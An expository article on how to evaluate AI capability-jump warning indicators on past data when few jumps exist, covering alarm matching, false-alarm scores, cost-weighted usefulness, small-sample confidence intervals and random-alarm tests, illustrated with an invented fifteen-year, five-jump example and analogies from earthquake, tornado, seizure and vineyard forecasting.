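# Scoring AI warning indicators when only a few capability jumps exist

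## Jumps, alarms and a worked example with five jumps

A warning indicator for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity that people track because they expect it to change before AI capabilities jump. Forecasters of earthquakes, tornadoes and epileptic seizures use similar indicators and test them in much the same way, by comparing the dates of past alarms with the dates of events. The AI record contains very few jumps, so an indicator's good or poor record may be due to luck.

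Governments want such indicators because reacting takes time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress could outpace normal policymaking once AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems, so preparations have to come first. They propose that companies report, among other things, the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Anthropic, an AI company, already reports a figure of this kind. In March 2026, AI systems carried out 1% of its research and development work on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August they carried out 26%. A test has to show whether a rise like that comes before a jump or only along with it.

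Other candidate indicators include the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, their scores on research-engineering benchmarks, and signs from inside AI companies such as hiring patterns and spending. Participants suggested these at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET expects benchmarks to be leading indicators of research automation, because a capability exists before people adopt it, and expects company data to lag. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) most often named coding ability as the sign that would change their minds, and several pointed to the task lengths that the nonprofit METR measures.

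CSET found that observers who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress can each explain away the same result. Both sides could check a count of past alarms and past jumps, though it would not end their disagreement about what the evidence means.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed policy response. Testing an indicator on past data still requires a threshold, so that anyone can tell whether it gave an alarm, but it doesn't require deciding how a government should respond.

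### Why there are so few jumps

A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do, or in how fast they improve, well above what the earlier trend predicted. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which produce a chain of intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, one straight line fitted best. Whether a jump occurred in those months therefore depends on the measure, so a list of jumps is of little use unless it names the measure used.

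A jump can also occur in just one skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was improving steadily. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

The record for AI in its present form is short. The broad index that Epoch AI used goes back only to March 2022, and its coding test had about one year of results from before reasoning models, which left little statistical power to detect a break. Waiting will help only slowly, because jumps are rare by definition. If large departures from the trend came every few months, they would become the trend.

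Measuring more often does not help much either. Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*, faced the same problem with four years of daily vineyard data but only eight disease-risk events a year. They point out that the amount of independent information depends on the number of seasons and events, not on how many overlapping stretches of data a researcher takes from the record. Similarly, weekly benchmark scores would show each AI jump in more detail but would not increase the number of jumps.

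### How a test on past data works

The tester first sets a threshold, and an alarm occurs when the indicator crosses it. The tester also sets an alarm window, the period after an alarm within which a jump counts as predicted. The tester must make both choices before looking at the results, because someone who knows the dates of the jumps can nearly always find a threshold that fits them. Dimitrovski and colleagues chose their threshold on data from 2022 and applied it unchanged to 2023. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026), a review that covers earthquake forecasting, also calls for making these choices in advance and adds that testers should estimate performance on independent data.

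The list of jumps needs its own rule for when events close together count as one. If two striking AI models appear three months apart, counting them as one jump or two changes the total by a fifth in a record with five jumps. Other fields set a fixed minimum gap between events. The vineyard researchers counted a new event only after at least five disease-free days, and found that their results shifted when they changed that gap. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a set of standards for software that detects epileptic seizures, advises merging seizures less than 90 seconds apart. Neither gap has deep theory behind it, but the rule should make no use of the indicator, because otherwise the tester could define the jumps to fit the alarms.

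Testers also need a rule for counting alarms. If an indicator stays above its threshold for a year, a tester could count that as one alarm or as twelve monthly ones. In *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy*, each warning lasted 90 minutes, and overlapping warnings merged into one longer warning.

The last step is to match alarms to jumps. A jump inside an alarm window is a hit, and the time from the alarm to the jump is the lead time. A jump outside every alarm window is a miss. An alarm whose window ends without a jump is a false alarm.

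These definitions are harder to apply when a warning comes after the event has begun. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined 31 years of American tornado warnings and found many that forecasters issued when the tornado was already on the ground. In 2016, warnings preceded 50% of tornadoes and came during another 14%, so the hit rate for that year is 50% or 64%, depending on whether late warnings count. Until October 2007, the National Weather Service officially counted them as hits. Brooks and Correia note that under this rule, a system that detected every tornado only after it formed would have a perfect score.

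The same problem arises with AI. If late alarms counted, company data that responds only after a much stronger model is in use could look like an excellent indicator. The example below uses the stricter rule, which counts an alarm only if it comes before the jump.

### An invented example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Someone has tracked an indicator monthly for fifteen years (180 months), several times longer than Epoch AI's index. The record contains five capability jumps. The indicator crossed its threshold seven times, and each crossing put the following nine months under alarm.

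| Month of alarm | Months under alarm | Month of jump | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15–23 | none | – | False alarm |
| 37 | 38–46 | 41 | 4 months | Hit |
| 62 | 63–71 | none | – | False alarm |
| 80 | 81–89 | 89 | 9 months | Hit |
| no alarm | – | 108 | – | Miss |
| 119 | 120–128 | 121 | 2 months | Hit |
| 140 | 141–149 | none | – | False alarm |
| 160 | 161–169 | 165 | 5 months | Hit |

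The alarms don't overlap, so together they cover 63 months, or 35% of the record. Four jumps were hits and one was a miss. Three of the seven alarms were false. The lead times, from shortest to longest, are 2, 4, 5 and 9 months.

The jump in month 89 shows how much the results can depend on the length of the window. It fell in the last month of its alarm. With an eight-month window, the same indicator and jumps would have produced three hits, two misses and four false alarms.

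### The cell with no natural count

Testers usually arrange these results in a two-by-two table, with alarms in the rows and jumps in the columns.

| | Jump | No jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hits: 4 | False alarms: 3 |
| **No alarm** | Misses: 1 | Quiet time without an alarm: ? |

The right-hand column covers quiet time, when no jump is close enough for an alarm to be correct. A false alarm is an alarm in quiet time. The fourth cell is for occasions in quiet time when the indicator gave no alarm.

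Three of the four cells are easy to fill because jumps and alarms are separate events with dates. The fourth cell counts correct silences, but silence is continuous, and nothing marks where one correct silence ends and the next begins. SciTeX's *ADR-0001* (2026), a design note for open-source software that scores seizure warnings, says this cell "has no canonical unit".

In the example, the fourth cell, which counts quiet periods without an alarm, depends heavily on the unit of time. An alarm in any of the nine months before a jump would have been correct, so the five jumps account for 45 months. The other 135 months are quiet time, assuming no jump followed soon after the record ended. If the unit is a nine-month slot, to match the length of an alarm, quiet time holds 15 slots. Three contain false alarms, so the fourth cell is 12. If the unit is a month, the cell is 132, and if it is a day,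 the cell is about 4,100. For the same indicator, the share of jump-free cases that set off an alarm falls from 20% to about 2% and then to less than 0.1%.

SciTeX uses slots as long as the alarm window, but it also excludes one window's length after each event, which would reduce the 12 slots to 7. According to its documentation, the competing conventions are defensible, and the choice between them can change the results by orders of magnitude on the same data.

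Some forecasts come with a natural unit. *Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) describes an evaluation of official Chinese predictions. The evaluation divided the country into 3,743 small cells and time into years. Each cell in each year had either a prediction or none, and either an earthquake or none, so the quiet cases could be counted. An agency that published a yes-or-no forecast of an AI jump every quarter would also create such a unit, but an indicator that can cross its threshold at any moment has no natural unit.

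Where no unit exists, a tester can fill the empty cell with an assumed number. Brooks and Correia did this for tornadoes by assuming that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered produced a tornado. They call the value arbitrary but report that it affects the size of their results and not the pattern. In the invented example, the same assumption would imply 50 situations for the five jumps and put 42 of them in the empty cell.

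Many researchers leave the cell empty. Böttcher, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Intra- and Inter-Subject Perspectives on the Detection of Focal Onset Motor Seizures*, did not count correct silences and reported false alarms per 24 hours. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, plot the share of earthquakes missed against the fraction of space and time under alarm. An AI indicator covers only time, so the corresponding figure is the share of time under alarm, here 35%.

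A figure like this has to be reported with the number of hits because, as Luen and Stark point out, an alarm that covers the whole period catches every earthquake but gives no useful information.

Catching four of the five jumps doesn't by itself show whether the indicator is good or was lucky. Its alarms covered more than a third of the fifteen years, and an indicator with no connection to AI would probably have caught a jump or two. Luen and Stark write that almost any method of predicting earthquakes will succeed occasionally. In the vineyard study, Dimitrovski and colleagues built models that used the date but no weather data, and two of them caught seven of the eight events in the test year.

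## Counting missed jumps and false alarms together

Counting only missed jumps or only false alarms can make a worthless indicator look perfect, because an indicator that is always on misses no jumps and one that never gives an alarm has no false alarms. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) make this point about weather warnings in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. Agencies often report the hit rate of these warnings together with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that were false.

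Reporting both figures helps, but setting a target for each can still lead to bad warnings. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology wants its fire-weather warnings to have a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false-alarm ratio of at most 0.4 each year. Taggart and colleagues describe a forecaster who, late in the year, is comfortably meeting the first target but has too many false alarms to meet the second, and whose best strategy is then to warn only when dangerous weather is almost certain. The indicator in the invented example, with four hits, one miss and three false alarms, would meet the first target and narrowly fail the second.

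### The forecaster's dilemma

People often check forecasts only after a dramatic event. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers praised the economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official who had not warned the public, although the scientists later won on appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how, when people judge forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting disaster becomes a winning strategy and skilful forecasters look bad.

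The paper demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything about each outcome that anyone could know in advance. A second, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

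Real forecasts showed the same pattern. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did poorly when they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth or the highest inflation. In those high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

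The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulations, the better forecaster still scored better on extreme outcomes if most of each outcome was predictable. AI jumps are probably less predictable than that. An analyst who announces a jump every quarter will "predict" every jump that occurs, and a review that looks only at the jumps will miss the false alarms in the other quarters.

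Lerch and colleagues conclude that arguably the only remedy is to evaluate all forecasts, including those for periods when nothing happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, adds that evaluators should group cases by what the forecaster predicted, not by what happened. If someone gave a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of many years, a crisis should have occurred in about 10% of those years. Grouping by outcome misleads even when the forecasts are as good as possible, because the largest outcomes tend to be the ones chance pushed above the forecast. In Tichy's supermarket example, every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because expected sales are always above zero.

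The hit rate is the share of jumps that were preceded by an alarm, which groups cases by outcome, while the false-alarm ratio groups them by forecast, as the share of alarms with no jump afterward. A tester who reports only the hit rate makes the mistake Tichy describes.

For forecasts that give probabilities, statisticians have also designed scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes and still reward honest forecasts. Simply multiplying an ordinary score by a larger weight for extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the specially designed scores ranked the forecasters correctly, but they generally gave no more statistical power than ordinary scores.

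### The main scores

The table below uses H for hits, M for misses and F for false alarms. The example has 45 pre-jump months, nine for each jump, and 135 quiet months.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | H / (H + M) | 4/5 = 80% |
| False-alarm ratio | F / (H + F) | 3/7 = 43% |
| False-alarm rate | F / quiet months | 3/135 = 2.2% |
| Critical success index | H / (H + M + F) | 4/8 = 50% |
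| Noise-to-signal ratio | (F / quiet months) / (H / pre-jump months) | (3/135) / (4/45) = 0.25 |

Meteorologists often use the critical success index for rare events because it can be calculated without counting correct silences. However, it weights misses and false alarms equally. Taggart and colleagues also point out that the best strategy for raising the index depends on the forecaster's own record. A forecaster should warn when the chance of an event exceeds H / (2H + M + F), which is one third in the example. Forecasters with worse records should therefore warn at lower probabilities, which is an odd rule for a public service.

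The noise-to-signal ratio comes from economic research on currency and banking crises. It divides the rate of alarms in quiet months by the rate in the months before a crisis. A ratio of 1 means that alarms are equally common in both, as they would be on average if placed at random. An indicator that is always on also scores 1, so it does no better than random alarms. In the example, alarms are a quarter as common in quiet months as in pre-jump months. However, an indicator that gave one alarm in fifteen years, just before a jump, would have a perfect ratio of 0 despite missing the other four jumps, so the ratio should be reported with the hit rate.

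### How one record gives both 2% and 43%

Both percentages use the same three false alarms. The false-alarm rate is three divided by the 135 quiet months, and the false-alarm ratio is three divided by all seven alarms. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for meteorologists, distinguishes the two and cautions that forecasters can lower the ratio by deliberately issuing too few warnings.

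The abbreviation FAR adds to the confusion, and readers have to check which denominator it uses. Meteorologists use it for the false alarm ratio. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, use it for the number of false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation. Their alarms are meant to predict disruptions, events that can damage a tokamak, which is a doughnut-shaped fusion device.

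A formula in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) connects the two figures:

share of alarms that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

In the example, p is the share of months that come before a jump (45/180), h is the share of those months in which an alarm began (4/45), and f is the share of quiet months in which one began (3/135). With these values, 4/7 of the alarms are correct and 3/7 are false. The rates h and f must use the same unit of time. Someone who put the 80% hit rate in place of h would wrongly conclude that 92% of alarms were correct.

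The formula also shows why most alarms are false when jumps are rare. If the record had only one jump and the indicator had the same h and f, about 83% of its alarms would be false, even though its false-alarm rate would still be 2.2%.

Someone responding to a new alarm needs to know what share of past alarms were false, which is 43% here. The other four of the seven alarms came before a jump, so on this record the chance that a jump will follow within nine months is about 57%, with a very wide margin of error. Someone deciding whether to adopt the indicator also needs to know how often it will interrupt other work. Three false alarms in fifteen years is one every five years, which is easier to plan around than a percentage of months.

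The 2.2% is useful mainly for comparing thresholds or indicators on the same record, because it depends on the unit of time. Koshizuka and Yaguchi, for example, aimed for false alarms in about 1% of normal runs of each machine. That equals 126 false alarms per 24 hours of operation on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, and 1,300 on Alcator C-Mod, an American one, because runs on C-Mod are much shorter.

### ROC curves

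Lowering the threshold usually catches more jumps and causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *Targeted Event Detection* (Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban, 2010) adapts the curve to events that can start at any time. An event is a hit if the signal exceeds the threshold at least once within a set window. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet time in which the signal exceeds the threshold. Because the paper is about detection, its window follows the start of an event. Scoring a warning requires a window before the event starts.

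With five jumps, each one caught raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points, so the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate has only five steps. Suppose that as the tester lowers the threshold, the indicator catches one jump when it is above the threshold for 2% of quiet time, and the others at 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The area under the curve, a common summary, is the average of 98%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 40%, or 0.81. If the tester drops the jump caught at 60%, perhaps because it appears on only one benchmark, the area rises to 0.91.

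The number of events can change by much more than one. When Dimitrovski and colleagues required seven disease-free days between vineyard events instead of five, the number of events in the test year fell from eight to three, which would leave a curve with three steps.

The usual benchmark for a ROC curve is a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, which represents guessing. Guessing does better than that when an alarm at any time within a window counts as catching the jump, because each jump then gives it several chances to be right. Stuetzle and colleagues imagine a monkey that sounds an alarm at random with probability a at each time step. With a window of W steps, it catches a share 1 − (1 − a)^W of the events. A random alarm that went off in 2.2% of months would catch 18% of jumps with a nine-month window.

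In one of their simulations, a general-purpose change detector did worse than the monkey at moderate false-alarm rates. Its alarms came in long runs, and a second alarm in the same window adds nothing to the hit rate. Many AI measurements also stay high once they have risen, so an indicator built on them could have the same weakness.

*From Prediction to Practice* (2026), which evaluates warnings of low blood sugar, notes that the false-alarm rate may not change steadily with the threshold once the system suppresses repeated alarms. The same can happen when a tester counts threshold crossings, because a lower threshold can merge two short false alarms into one long one.

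A large area under the curve doesn't guarantee good alarms at the threshold people use. On C-Mod, one of Koshizuka and Yaguchi's methods had an average area of 0.87. With a threshold fixed beforehand, it caught 23% of disruptions in time, and 64% of its alarms were false under their strict counting rules.

One way to choose the threshold is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tests this approach on financial securities, with limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms per security per year. The system caught 11.5%, 24.1% and 42.5% of episodes respectively. On new data, the false-alarm rates were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, so a threshold chosen on past data matches the intended rate only approximately.

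### When misses and false alarms have different costs

People who prepare for a jump that never comes lose time and money, and perhaps some trust, while a missed jump catches them unprepared. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, and a combined score should reflect the difference.

In the example, never giving an alarm results in five misses. Using the indicator reduces the misses to one but adds three false alarms. The indicator is therefore better than never giving an alarm if three false alarms are less bad than four misses, that is, if a false alarm is less than 4/3 as bad as a miss.

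The other simple policy is to be on alert all the time. Over fifteen years, that means 20 nine-month alarms in a row, of which five contain a jump and 15 are false. The indicator does better than this policy as long as a miss counts as less than 12 false alarms.

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, turn this comparison into a score called "usefulness". They apply it to 15 banking crises in 15 European countries. It begins with the loss from using a model:

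L = μ·T₁·P₁ + (1 − μ)·T₂·P₂

Here T₁ is the share of pre-crisis periods that the model misses, and T₂ is the share of calm periods in which it gives a false alarm. P₁ is the share of all periods that are pre-crisis, and P₂ is the share that are calm. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the policymaker cares about missing a crisis compared with responding to a false alarm.

Never signalling gives a loss of μ·P₁, and always signalling gives a loss of (1 − μ)·P₂. Absolute usefulness is the smaller of these two losses minus the model's loss, L. Relative usefulness divides absolute usefulness by that smaller loss, so a perfect model scores 100% and a model that matches the better of the two policies scores 0%.

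The invented record splits into 20 nine-month periods, with P₁ = 5/20, P₂ = 15/20, T₁ = 1/5 and T₂ = 3/15. The table gives the total losses, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Never alarm | Always alarm | Use the indicator | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 3.5 | −40% |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 13 | 13% |
| 20 | 100 | 15 | 23 | −53% |

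An indicator can help one government but leave another worse off, depending on how much harm a miss does to each relative to a false alarm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, a government does better to prepare all the time than to wait for this indicator. No one has established the ratio for AI jumps. A tester can avoid choosing one by reporting the range over which the indicator beats both always preparing and never preparing. For this indicator, that range runs from a miss being 0.75 times as harmful as a false alarm to 12 times as harmful.

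These figures leave out the cost of responding to a correct alarm. Taggart and colleagues discuss a standard model that includes it. Preparation costs C each time an alarm sounds, and an event that arrives without preparation causes a loss of L. Responding to all seven alarms in the example would cost 7C and avoid 4L, so it is worthwhile if C is less than 4/7 of L. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, because a miss costs L − C more than a correct alarm. The fraction 4/7 is also the share of alarms that were correct, which is why the false-alarm ratio matters so much to someone facing an alarm. The model assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic for AI.

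Taggart and colleagues' score sets in advance how large the penalty for a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is penalized three times as heavily, forecasters should warn whenever the chance of the event exceeds 25%. Taggart and colleagues applied this ratio to two years of heavy-rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system and the official forecasters had almost the same total score, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecasters' penalty. A combined score can hide a difference like this, so misses and false alarms should also be reported separately.

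### Matching rules that change the score

People often disagree about how to count repeated alarms. Suppose the indicator in the example had given a second alarm in month 163, before the jump in month 165. Koshizuka and Yaguchi credit one alarm per event and count any others as false, which would raise the false-alarm ratio from 43% to 50%. Counting both alarms as correct would instead lower the ratio to 38%, and merging them would leave it at 43%.

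Merging consecutive warnings into one episode makes a large difference to the false-alarm count when an indicator updates often. In the vineyard study, one model that used only the date gave warnings on about 49 days of the test year. Dimitrovski and colleagues grouped consecutive days into episodes and set slightly mistimed warnings aside, which left about four false episodes. For AI indicators, whether to merge alarms depends on the response they trigger. A second alarm should count separately if it would trigger a second costly review.

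Some testers require an alarm to last. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as missed if the alarm switches off before the failure happens. Under that rule, an indicator that crossed its threshold for one month and then fell back would get no credit for a jump five months later.

Testers also differ on how early an alarm can come and still count. Koshizuka and Yaguchi require a warning at least 40 milliseconds before a disruption but set no earliest time. That is reasonable for a machine that runs for seconds at a time. In a fifteen-year record, the same rule would count the missed jump in month 108 as a hit, because the indicator gave an alarm in month 80.

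A warning can be a near miss because of its timing. Dimitrovski and colleagues counted a vineyard warning as valid if it came three to seven days before an event, and put warnings up to two days outside that range in a separate category, neither correct nor strictly false. Under a similar rule, shortening the example's window to eight months would make the alarm in month 80 a near miss instead of a fourth false alarm, but the jump in month 89 would still count as missed.

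A near miss can also be a matter of size. Taggart and colleagues propose a smaller penalty when the outcome falls just short of the level that defines an event. An alarm followed by a rise slightly too small to count as a jump would then receive a smaller penalty than one followed by no change. The tester has to set this reduction in advance, for the same reason as the threshold.

Some alarms' windows are still open when the data end. An alarm in month 175, for example, would have a window running to month 184, four months after the record stops. Counting it as false would raise the false-alarm ratio to 50%, even though a jump could still come before the window closes. *InletScope* (2026), which tests warnings of sudden airflow failure in engine inlets, excludes the last stretch of data because the outcomes there aren't fully known.

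The exclusion should depend on when the alarm began, not on how it turned out. A tester who drops unresolved alarms but keeps those already followed by a jump will make the indicator look better than it is. In the example, excluding the last nine months reduces quiet time from 135 months to 126 and raises the false-alarm rate slightly, to 2.4%. With an AI indicator, people may care most about the excluded alarm because it is the current one.

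The hardest alarms to score are those that people acted on. Suppose the alarm in month 140 had led a government to restrict a training run, and the restriction prevented a jump. The record would show a false alarm. Counting it as a hit would lower the false-alarm ratio from 43% to 29%, and leaving it out would lower the ratio to 33%. No one can observe whether an action prevented a jump, so a tester can only record which alarms led to action and report the results all three ways.

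Acting on a warning can also make an indicator look more accurate than it is. The vineyard events came from records of fungicide treatment, not from direct observation of disease. If a grower sprayed because of a warning, the spraying would count as an event and the warning would appear correct. An AI alarm could likewise appear correct if it persuaded investors to pay for the larger training run that produced the jump. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers had already used the name "forecaster's dilemma" in 1995 for forecasts that change what they predict. Tests on past data largely avoid this problem if nobody was following the indicator at the time.

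## What three, five or ten jumps can show

The indicator in the invented example caught four of five jumps, a hit rate of 80%. Anyone planning to rely on it needs to know its true hit rate, the share of jumps it would catch over a very long record under the same conditions. Five jumps give only a very uncertain estimate of that rate.

### Confidence intervals on the hit rate

Statisticians treat each jump like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "hit" with probability p. The chance of exactly k hits in n jumps is then

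C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n jumps are the hits.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every hit rate p at which the observed record would not be too unlikely. Its lower limit L is the hit rate at which four or more hits in five jumps would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 5L⁴(1 − L) + L⁵ = 0.025 gives 28%. Its upper limit U is the hit rate at which four or fewer hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − U⁵ = 0.025 gives 99.5%. The record is therefore consistent with an indicator that catches under a third of jumps and with one that almost never misses.

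Four of the seven alarms were correct, so by the same calculation the 95% interval for the share of correct alarms runs from 18% to 90%. Someone who sees a new alarm from this indicator therefore knows little about how seriously to take it.

| Record | Observed hit rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
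| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |

Earthquake researchers use this interval too. *ANADEF* (2026), which proposes a new earthquake alarm, attaches exact intervals to its hit rates.

The formula in most textbooks is simpler, but it fails on small samples. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for four hits in five gives 45% to 115%. For a perfect record, such as five hits in five, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the indicator is certain never to miss.

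Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, examined this problem for tests of language models. They simulated test results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions from models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The textbook interval and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, both did so too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. More data doesn't always help. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate that when the true rate is 50%, the textbook interval contains it 89% of the time with a sample of 10 and 85% with a sample of 12.

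The exact interval has the opposite fault. It is usually wider than necessary, because it guarantees containing the true value at least 95% of the time. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and for the larger samples needed to offset it. Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximate method, for small samples. For four hits in five, it gives 38% to 96%. The choice of method makes little practical difference here, because both intervals' lower limits are close to the 35% hit rate that random alarms would achieve on average.

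If an indicator's true hit rate is p, its chance of catching n jumps in a row is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the hit rate after a perfect record. This bound is 0.05^(1/n), or 37% after three jumps, 55% after five and 74% after ten. A tester would need 29 hits in a row to show with the same confidence that an indicator catches at least 90% of jumps.

The bound also applies to misses, so an indicator that missed all three of its jumps could still have a true hit rate of up to 63%.

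Comparing two indicators is even harder, because only the jumps that one caught and the other missed help to tell them apart. Suppose one indicator caught all five jumps and another, with the same amount of alarm time, caught none. If two equally good indicators differed on all five jumps, one or the other would catch all five 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit.

### How much the prior decides

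A Bayesian interval combines the record with a prior, which describes what someone believed about the hit rate beforehand. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues show that, with this prior, beliefs about the hit rate after h hits and m misses follow a Beta(1 + h, 1 + m) distribution. For the example's four hits and one miss, this is Beta(5, 2), which has an average of 71% and a central 95% range of 36% to 96%.

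For someone who accepts the prior, the true hit rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. A 95% confidence interval means only that the method would produce an interval containing the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, though people often read it as a probability about the one interval they have.

Few people would regard every hit rate as equally likely. A sceptic might expect the indicator to do no better than random alarms, with a hit rate of 35%, and hold that belief as firmly as if ten earlier jumps supported it. That prior is Beta(3.5, 6.5). An enthusiast might expect a hit rate of 80% and be just as sure, which gives a prior of Beta(8, 2).

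| Prior | Average before | Average after 4 of 5 | 95% range after 4 of 5 | Average after 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 50% | 71% | 36% to 96% | 79% |
| Sceptic | 35% | 50% | 26% to 74% | 73% |
| Enthusiast | 80% | 80% | 57% to 95% | 80% |

After five jumps, the sceptic and the enthusiast still differ by 30 percentage points, and even after fifty they would differ by about eight. Because AI's record is so short, a Bayesian estimate depends mostly on the prior, and anyone who publishes such an estimate should show the results for several priors. A prior can also draw on jumps in other fields, if those are similar enough to be informative.

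### The random-alarm test

Earthquake researchers compare a hit rate with chance using the plot described earlier, of missed events against alarm time. They call it a Molchan diagram, after the researcher who introduced it. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (Molchan, 2008) refines it for alarms that cover both space and time.

An indicator that never gives an alarm sits at the top left of the diagram, with no alarm time and every jump missed, and one that is always on sits at the bottom right. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the straight line between these corners as the result of random guessing. If alarms cover 35% of the time at random, each jump has a 35% chance of falling during an alarm, so the alarms miss 65% of jumps on average. An indicator below the line has done better than the random average, as the one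 in the example did by missing 20%.

Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, measure the distance from the line as

H = 1 − (miss rate + share of time under alarm)

H is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. In the example, H is 1 − (0.20 + 0.35) = 0.45. They interpret the alarm share as the fraction of events an indicator catches by chance and H as the fraction it catches through skill, but both are rough estimates with only five jumps.

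Some researchers divide the hit rate by the alarm share instead, which gives 2.3 in the example. *ANADEF* warns that this ratio can become extremely large when the alarm share is small and events are few. An indicator with a single nine-month alarm that caught one of the five jumps would score 4, but a random alarm of that length would catch at least one jump 23% of the time.

To check whether a point lies below the line by luck, Zechar and Jordan use the binomial formula again, this time with the alarm share τ as the probability of a hit. The chance of at least h hits in N jumps is

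P = Σ C(N, k) · τ^k · (1 − τ)^(N − k), summed from k = h to N

With N = 5, h = 4 and τ = 0.35, the chance of exactly four hits is 0.049 and the chance of five is 0.005. Random alarms would therefore do at least as well as the example indicator 5.4% of the time. Researchers usually require 5% or less, so the indicator narrowly fails.

*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) derives a minimum score from the same test. With five earthquakes, a method that scores above 0.46 on H passes regardless of its alarm share, and the example's score of 0.45 is just below that threshold.

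Small changes to the example would alter the result. If the alarm had been on for 61 months instead of 63, the indicator would pass with the same four hits. An eight-month window would miss the jump in month 89 and raise the probability from 5.4% to 18%. A tester should report the probability itself because it is more informative than a pass or a fail.

The test does not need a map, so it also works for warnings that cover only time, as AI alarms do. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* applies it to one such case, warnings of epileptic seizures. The paper converts the share of time each patient spent under warning into the hit rate that random warnings would have, then calculates the binomial probability. The system beat random warnings for all but one patient.

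Luen and Stark describe a real set of earthquake predictions with the same score as the example. A team claimed to have predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, and put the probability of doing so by chance below 1%. For four hits in five to be that unlikely, the alarms would have to cover less than about 22% of the monitored time and area, adjusted for how often earthquakes strike each place.

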